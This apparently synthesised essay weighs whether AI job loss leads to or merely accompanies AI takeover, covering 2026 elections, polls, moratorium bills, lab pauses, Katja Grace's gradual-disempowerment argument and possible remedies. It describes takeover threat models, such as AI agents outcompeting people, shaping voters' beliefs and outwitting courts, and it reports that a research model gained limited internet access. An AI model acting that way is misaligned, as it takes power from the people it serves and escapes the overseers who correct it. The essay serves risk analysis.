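A California tax on fortunes over $1 billion appeared headed for defeat after well-funded opposition from technology leaders, according to Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*. Prominent Democrats, including the state's governor, opposed it too, so the industry's money may not have decided the result.

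### Job loss as a warning

Most people find it much easier to imagine losing their job than a superintelligence seizing power. If AI takes jobs for several years before it can take over, voters could come to see how powerful it is while they can still act. This would make a takeover less likely only if people blamed AI for the job losses and demanded limits on the most advanced research, and those limits took effect in time.

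Elections could do more to stop a superintelligence than the revolt some people expect, in which unemployed crowds destroy data centres. A law can apply to every company in the country at once. Attacking data centres seems a poor method, since companies can keep copies of their models in many places and governments can guard the buildings.

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, 64% already thought AI was developing too quickly, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

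Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten people thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half gave competition with China the same importance. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people.

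The poll suggests that a politician could campaign on both protecting jobs and keeping human control over AI without losing many voters. It doesn't show that fear for jobs makes people want human control, since the same people could hold both views for separate reasons. A complete halt has less support. In another September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development, not stop it.

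These fears spread while unemployment was about 4% and companies blamed few layoffs on AI. Mills reported that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told a panel that younger union members in Michigan were afraid for the careers they were just starting. Mamo said technology executives had publicly predicted widespread job losses without explaining how AI would help ordinary people. So the political response can begin before most of the job losses happen, which gives it a better chance of arriving before superintelligence, and it might not require mass unemployment.

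### What voters and politicians have tried to limit

The clearest results of the November 2026 elections were on data centres. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests, and that Democratic and Republican areas voted similarly. People objected to higher electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. Some in focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", which is at least partly a complaint about jobs.

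Polls differ on how much AI influenced votes for candidates. A Republican polling firm found that AI drove 1% of votes, the lowest of any issue on its list. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite another poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Both results could be right if the first poll asked for the single most important issue, because a voter who cared most about the cost of living could also care a great deal about AI. In the second poll, too, more voters cited issues such as corruption and the cost of living than cited AI.

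Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governor's race after campaigning to keep a moratorium on building data centres until the state passes new rules on water, electricity, air and property rights. Texas accounts for 41% of the new American data-centre capacity expected in 2028, Curi reports. Nearly two-thirds of that year's new capacity could face delays, counting other states whose new governors might restrict construction. Most analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

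Some politicians have connected job loss with human survival. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until the country has strong safeguards. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the bill would stop a race to be the first country to "eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs" or to build an AI "that destroys the planet".

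The safeguards would have to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers and keep it from raising electricity prices. A House version followed in June. It would ban new and expanded data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive law on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects (Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

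In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also unveiled a bill that would pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

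*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Sanders defended it by asking whether people really wanted a machine that could act outside human control, not by talking about unemployment. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of Congress, but President Trump opposes slowing AI down and could veto the bill.

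Unions do not all want the same limits on AI. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that some unions are seeking stronger protections, while construction unions already benefit from the data centre boom. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes union leaders who embrace AI and face resistance from their members. An electrician who expects years of data centre work has little reason to support a moratorium, even if it would protect a clerk's job.

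### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

AI companies briefly stopped some of their most advanced work in 2026, citing reasons unrelated to jobs. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

Anthropic acted without such an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He says Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

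Amodei, who runs Anthropic, does worry about employment. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) lists serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on these risks can keep up. But Anthropic chose security and alignment as the areas that had to improve before it trained another model. Public anger may have made the decision easier, though neither company gave that as a reason.

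| Measure in 2026 | Main reasons given | Effect on the most advanced research |
|---|---|---|
| Local votes on data centres | Electricity bills, water, the environment | Indirect, through less new computing power |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's proposed moratorium | Human safety, workers, energy prices, the environment | Indirect, but nationwide |
| Sanders and Casar's proposed ban | Loss of human control | Direct and permanent for superintelligence |
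| OpenAI's pause | A model gained limited internet access | Direct, for 11 days |
| Anthropic's delay | Security and alignment | Direct, for at least six weeks |

The measures that act directly on advanced research are motivated by worries about control and security. Concern for jobs is one of the reasons for limiting data centres, which affects research only indirectly, if at all. This weakens the warning argument but does not refute it, because voters who are angry about jobs or electricity could elect politicians who then restrict superintelligence for other reasons. Curi reports that the elections added several advocates of AI safety to Congress, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack technology leaders who dig bunkers for themselves while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

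### Limits that miss the most advanced research

A shortage of data centres might slow job losses more than it slowed research. An AI company uses the same kinds of chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. If it couldn't get enough chips, it could raise prices, serve fewer customers and keep its researchers supplied. Insurers and law firms would then automate less work, while research on dangerous systems continued. The company could not do this indefinitely without losing revenue, but it might manage for a year or two.

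New moratoriums might also come too late. Curi notes that most of the American data centres expected in 2027 are already under construction, so moratoriums would mainly affect capacity from 2028 onwards. The AI 2027 group's latest forecasts put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher before then. But if Erdil and Barnett are right that limited computing power will hold back self-improving AI, and progress is slower than those forecasts, moratoriums could delay superintelligence considerably.

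Laws against layoffs could make a takeover more likely. Mamo suggested training for workers and possibly rules on layoffs linked to AI, though he admitted that such rules would be hard to enforce and that even telling when automation had caused a job loss would be hard. If the rules worked, they would protect people's incomes, which is a good reason to consider them. But they would also make employers adopt AI more slowly without slowing AI research, so takeover-capable AI would be more likely to arrive while most people still had jobs. Voters who were watching for mass job loss as a warning might then relax because it had not happened.

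Some proposals would limit AI research directly. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Such a law could work even if it saved nobody's job. Politicians would have to explain to frightened workers why it mattered, perhaps by arguing that slower research would also give the economy more time to adjust.

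### Economic crisis and the race between states

Mass unemployment might make governments less willing to slow AI down. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and Sanders believes Trump is mainly concerned about the economic effects. Both concerns could grow in a crisis. A government with falling tax revenue might see faster AI as its best hope of growth. It might also expect a rival that automated first to capture its export markets and build better weapons.

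A slowdown in one country might also achieve little. Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that the lead is short but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which probably requires an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. His group's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

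Unemployment could help such negotiations if it hit both countries. Each government would face angry citizens and have a reason to slow down, provided that the other did too. Sanders compares an agreement to the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union. But if American workers lost their jobs several years before Chinese workers did, only the American government would be under that pressure, and China could use the time to catch up.

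A deal to limit AI would be easier to reach before governments depend on AI for revenue. Suppose a country pays 100 million unemployed people a basic income from taxes on AI companies. A ban on training more powerful models might preserve most of that money, but switching off models already in use would cut the payments and anger the recipients, whose votes had once made limits possible. While most voters still earn wages, a government can take either measure without cutting off their main source of income.

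## Whether the two dangers are stages or effects of one cause

The direct and enabling readings both treat job loss as a stage on the way to extinction, so preventing job loss should save lives. In the April 2026 essay *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace instead presents both dangers as effects of one cause, which is that humans have to compete with more capable AI agents that have different goals.

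### One blow or many small defeats

Grace's argument for extinction has three steps: people will build AI that can do everything better than humans, turn it into agents that act independently in the world and pursue their own goals, and fail to give those agents the right goals. Humans would then find it harder to get resources and influence, and to use them for human goals.

Grace calls killing everyone a "pretty wild corner case" of how an AI agent could use its competence to get its way. People normally get their way by earning salaries, investing, making allies, persuading others and taking part in politics, and AI agents could beat them at all of these. Grace expects losing these ordinary contests to ruin humanity even if no AI ever attacks, because the agents' goals would win out "in one crushing step" or in "a trillion small familiar ways".

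Job loss is the most visible part of this defeat. Grace accepts that if people lost their jobs but kept every other source of influence, the upheaval would be excruciating but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. She doesn't believe they would keep those other sources. If AI is so much better than people that nobody will hire a human, it will probably also be better at political strategy and persuasion, and people will have only as much power as AI chooses to give them.

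People who become economically obsolete do not necessarily lose their power or income. An unemployable person's vote counts as much as anyone else's, and a landowner can collect rent without having marketable skills. But votes and property titles protect people less if AI agents shape what voters believe and can outwit the courts. The step from obsolescence to powerlessness is therefore much more convincing for AI that pursues its own goals than for AI that follows instructions.

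Grace claims that the two dangers are the same issue "in a lot of cases", but doesn't estimate how many. She allows two exceptions. People could lose their jobs without dying out if AI cared about them in the right way. They could also die out while still employed if an extremely competent AI decided to exterminate them.

*AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, a companion post from two days earlier, distinguishes three developments. Grace thinks the first, a flood of cheap cognitive labour, would be "actively great" on its own. The second, a more unequal distribution of that labour, would be bad but not fatal. The extinction risk comes from combining these with the third, the "new guys", AI agents whose values don't favour a long and flourishing human future and who would probably end up with most of the new labour.

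On this account, the two dangers share only part of their cause. Ability and low cost are enough for AI to cause unemployment, since an accountant can lose a job to obedient software as easily as to an agent with plans of its own. Extinction also requires the AI to have the wrong goals, which need not be malicious. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, explains that a takeover requires no hostility or consciousness, only a conflict of objectives over something like energy or computing power.

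A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, sees the slow route as one of two paths to human extinction. The co-author expects AI to surpass human intelligence in roughly five years unless people change course. Humanity could then go extinct quickly, through rogue AI, or gradually, and the co-author thinks such an outcome could be more likely than not.

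### What readers replied

One reader of Grace's essay replied that even if AI took every job, whoever controlled the systems doing the work would still have plenty to eat. The reader considered it a separate problem from unemployment if the systems had rights or did more than follow their owners' instructions.

Another reader answered that nobody was likely to keep enough control even to feed themselves and their friends. The reader argued that for any part of humanity to survive, AI would have to care at least slightly about what at least one person wanted, and that nobody knows how to build AI like that. The reader thought this applied equally to sudden and slow defeat.

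A critic in the discussion then alleged that the goalposts had been moved. The critic took the essay to claim that unemployment would cause extinction even if nothing else did, so an AI that went rogue and launched nuclear weapons would not be an example. The critic is right that the direct reading has to show this, but Grace never claims it, and she says that losing jobs alone would probably not be fatal. Her title may have contributed to the misunderstanding, since "often the same" is easy to read as "one causes the other".

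Other replies widened her first exception, suggesting that people might survive mass unemployment if public anger led to a ban on AI, if an early takeover attempt failed and frightened governments into action, or if humans won a war against AI. One reader also thought that AI obeying its developers would be enough to avoid extinction, even if it didn't care about people in general. That could leave a few developers in charge of everyone else, which is bad in another way. This reader thought the real disagreement was about how hard alignment is.

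Davidson had reached a similar view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at misalignment and concentrated power, not as an important separate risk. Habryka went further in the argument under *In defense of technological unemployment*, saying he had no idea whether AI would cause unemployment before it killed everyone, for reasons that had little to do with unemployment.

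### What if nobody lost their job?

A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm but doesn't cause it. Low air pressure causes both, in the standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*. The barometer falls before the storm arrives, so the order of two events can't show whether the first causes the second.

We can settle this by asking what would happen if somebody interfered with the barometer. If they glued its needle in place, the storm would still arrive. This test treats causes as handles for changing their effects, as many social scientists and statisticians do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys this idea. To test whether job loss is a stage, we can imagine that governments somehow prevented it while AI kept the same abilities and goals. If extinction became less likely, job loss was a stage,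 but if the danger stayed the same, it was only another effect of whatever caused the extinction.

The condition about AI staying the same is important because cancelling all AI research would save people's jobs and perhaps their lives, but that wouldn't show that they survived because they kept their jobs.

Grace's own analogy fails to illustrate two effects of one cause. She compares asking whether someone worries more about unemployment or extinction to asking whether they wear a seatbelt to avoid flying through the windscreen or to avoid dying. But flying through the windscreen is what kills the driver, so it is a stage on the way to death, and a seatbelt saves the driver by preventing it. A better analogy would be a crash that smashes the headlights and kills the driver, because unbreakable headlights would not save the driver.

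The difference is easy to miss in statistics. In an invented set of 1,000 possible futures, 200 contain superior AI with the wrong goals.

| Kind of future | Number | End in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superior AI with the wrong goals, mass job loss | 180 | 90 |
| Superior AI with the wrong goals, no mass job loss | 20 | 10 |
| No such AI, mass job loss | 300 | 0 |
| No such AI, no mass job loss | 500 | 0 |

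Extinction follows in 90 of the 480 futures with mass job loss (about 19%) and in 10 of the 520 without it (about 2%). Saving every job would not reduce the number of extinctions, because half of the 200 dangerous futures end in extinction whether or not people lose their jobs. The total would stay at 100, though someone who saw only the percentages might expect it to fall to about 19.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this pattern in a book published in 1956. If two events happen together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, his principle implies that they have a common cause and that they become independent once that cause is held fixed (*Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012). If extinction and job loss were unrelated, about 48 of the 100 extinctions would fall in futures with job loss, but 90 do. Within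 the 200 dangerous futures, the chance of extinction is 50% with or without job loss, so the two are independent there. Philosophers have found exceptions to the principle, but it holds in this example.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a third possible explanation for a correlation, which is that the supposed effect is the cause. The race ending of *AI 2027* comes close to this, because humans lose control first and superintelligence then spreads through the economy and takes their jobs.

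The enabling reading would give different numbers within the 200 dangerous futures. Suppose a society with full employment could stop most takeovers, so that extinction followed in only 4 of the 20 dangerous futures where people kept their jobs. There would then be 94 extinctions in all, and saving every job would reduce them to about 40. People who disagree about the enabling reading therefore disagree about how much full employment would change the same dangerous AI's chance of winning, and nobody has data on that.

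Grace's slow version doesn't fit the common-cause picture perfectly either. If AI agents grow rich partly by earning wages that people used to earn, job loss would be a minor stage on the way to extinction as well as an effect of the same cause, and a ban on hiring the agents would take away some of their income. But they could still get money and influence from investments, alliances and politics, and the ban would have to survive their lobbying.

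### When the warning changes the outcome

People may respond to job loss by voting, striking or panicking, and this could change what AI companies do next. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for leaving this out. He argues that their accounts contain plenty of feedback, but only feedback that makes the danger worse, in which society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

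Jedlička's point is partly that beliefs about AI could have real effects before the AI exists. In the same way, a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. He uses "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society caused by people expecting superintelligence, and thinks that this break, as well as the technology itself, may cause some of the most serious disruption.

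Jedlička's historical argument draws on Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door because people both invent it and decide whether to use it. This is a fair correction to stories in which nobody resists, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. In the arms races Jedlička describes, governments paid scientists to invent more technologies.

The results change if people react to mass job loss. Suppose it frightens voters into stopping AI in 20 of the 90 futures where extinction would otherwise have followed. That leaves 70 extinctions in the 480 futures with job loss (about 15%) and 10 in the 520 without. Job loss now prevents 20 extinctions, even though extinction is still more than seven times as likely after it, so a government that prevented job loss would raise the total from 80 to 100. This does not make unemployment desirable, but a government that protected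 jobs would need another way to make voters take the danger seriously.

### Which remedies would work

If job loss kills people directly, a remedy has to keep them fed and protected. If job loss makes a takeover easier, a remedy has to keep society strong or prevent the takeover attempt. If both dangers come from superior AI with the wrong goals, a remedy has to change the AI or stop people building it.

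| Remedy | Job loss kills directly | Job loss makes a takeover easier | Both come from one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Works while payments keep up with the cost of food and land | Helps society stay stable, but leaves it dependent on AI | Does not prevent extinction |
| Shared ownership of AI | Works while the law protects the shares | Much the same as basic income | Does not prevent extinction |
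| Protected human industries | Work if they give people bargaining power | Help most in power stations, courts and armed forces | Do not prevent extinction |
| Alignment research | Keeps owners alive, but not necessarily anyone else | Works if it prevents takeover attempts | Prevents extinction, but not job loss |
| Halt to superintelligence | Fails if AGI already does most work | Works if it covers every AI that could beat a weakened society | Works while it lasts |

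The money for a basic income may well exist. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) derives a threshold for how productive AI must be, compared with earlier automation, before its profits could pay for one indefinitely without new taxes or new jobs. AI could therefore fund a basic income this way only once it is very capable, and on the common-cause account capable AI is dangerous unless somebody has got its goals right.

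A basic income makes people dependent on the state, so it is harder to say whether they would keep receiving it. Lermen (2025), in *Universal Basic Income in an AGI Future*, distrusts promises from the people who would be paying. Elon Musk has promised a "universal high income", but Lermen points out that one of Musk's first moves in government was defunding foreign aid programmes, including one that treats HIV. Some of those cuts were later reversed.

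Lermen's main objection, though, is that we probably won't live to collect the payments. AI that could do every job, including research, policing and soldiering, could also end humanity if it were misaligned. This is a good argument about AI that can do everything, but it is weaker against economic obsolescence, because most people could lose their livelihoods to AI that is still very bad at running an army.

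Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* gives several reasons to doubt how well shares in AI companies would protect people, though they should do so better than a fixed payment because dividends can grow with the economy. Much of the growth would come from new companies that existing investors can't easily buy into. Managers usually know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know even more. AI agents that could keep money would also capture some of the gains. If existing owners lost 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they would have half their original share after about 69 rounds, and faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

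But people can still grow richer while their share of a fast-growing economy falls. Millidge himself thinks people might live far better than today even as they lose control of the economy, though their long-term survival would depend on how fiercely AI systems compete for the resources people need. Shared ownership therefore protects people fairly well against the direct danger. It does less to protect their ability to start projects and act without relying on a few dominant firms. *The blind spot in AI distribution debates* argues that people could lose this ability even with a secure income.

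Ownership also depends on AI obeying the law. A commenter under *In defense of technological unemployment* observed that if we had enough control to make AGI respect property, we could probably also make it obey laws against killing people and laws that give the poor public assistance. This weakens the case for shares as an alternative to alignment research, because shares protect people from AI only if that research has largely succeeded.

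Protecting human industries could mean reserving some jobs for people by law, or supporting industries that serve human needs, such as health care, which Critch hopes will help keep people alive. Whittlestone suggests choosing which jobs to protect by how much they help humanity keep power, which points to parts of politics, the economy and infrastructure. This aim differs from helping the unemployed. A law that saved the jobs of a million shop assistants would protect more incomes than one that kept people in charge of the power grid, but it would do less to help a society stop a takeover.

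Davidson would oppose reserving such jobs for humans forever. He thinks people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to AI could be a grave mistake once there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned. He compares human decision-makers in that world to a ten-year-old making big decisions. At most, he would accept protected jobs as a precaution, depending on how strong the evidence of alignment was.

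Alignment research has the widest gap between its effect on survival and its effect on jobs. If it fixed the goals of AI in all 200 dangerous futures in the example, it would prevent all 100 extinctions, but people might still lose their jobs in 480 futures. *The Economics of p(doom)* compares outcomes by their effect on human welfare and concludes that investing in alignment and safety is imperative. But the paper also describes another kind of takeover, in which people voluntarily hand over decisions because it is efficient or their competitors are doing it. Aligned AI might also serve only its owners.

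A halt to superintelligence would remove the first of Grace's three steps, AI that does everything better than humans. But a halt that came after AGI had taken most jobs would do little about the direct danger, because AGI systems working for competing firms could price people out of land without superintelligence. Preventing that outcome would require stopping AI development much earlier or combining the halt with shared ownership.

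Millidge would try to stop people from turning AI into independent agents. He would allow AI that carries out limited tasks, such as running a business process, but prevent populations of AI that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human oversight. This could help under all three accounts, because AI that can't own or pursue anything for itself has less reason to outbid people or overthrow them, though its human owners still might. Millidge thinks companies have little to gain from fully independent agents, but he worries that they will grant autonomy bit by bit because it is profitable, so he wants laws that keep a human in the loop.
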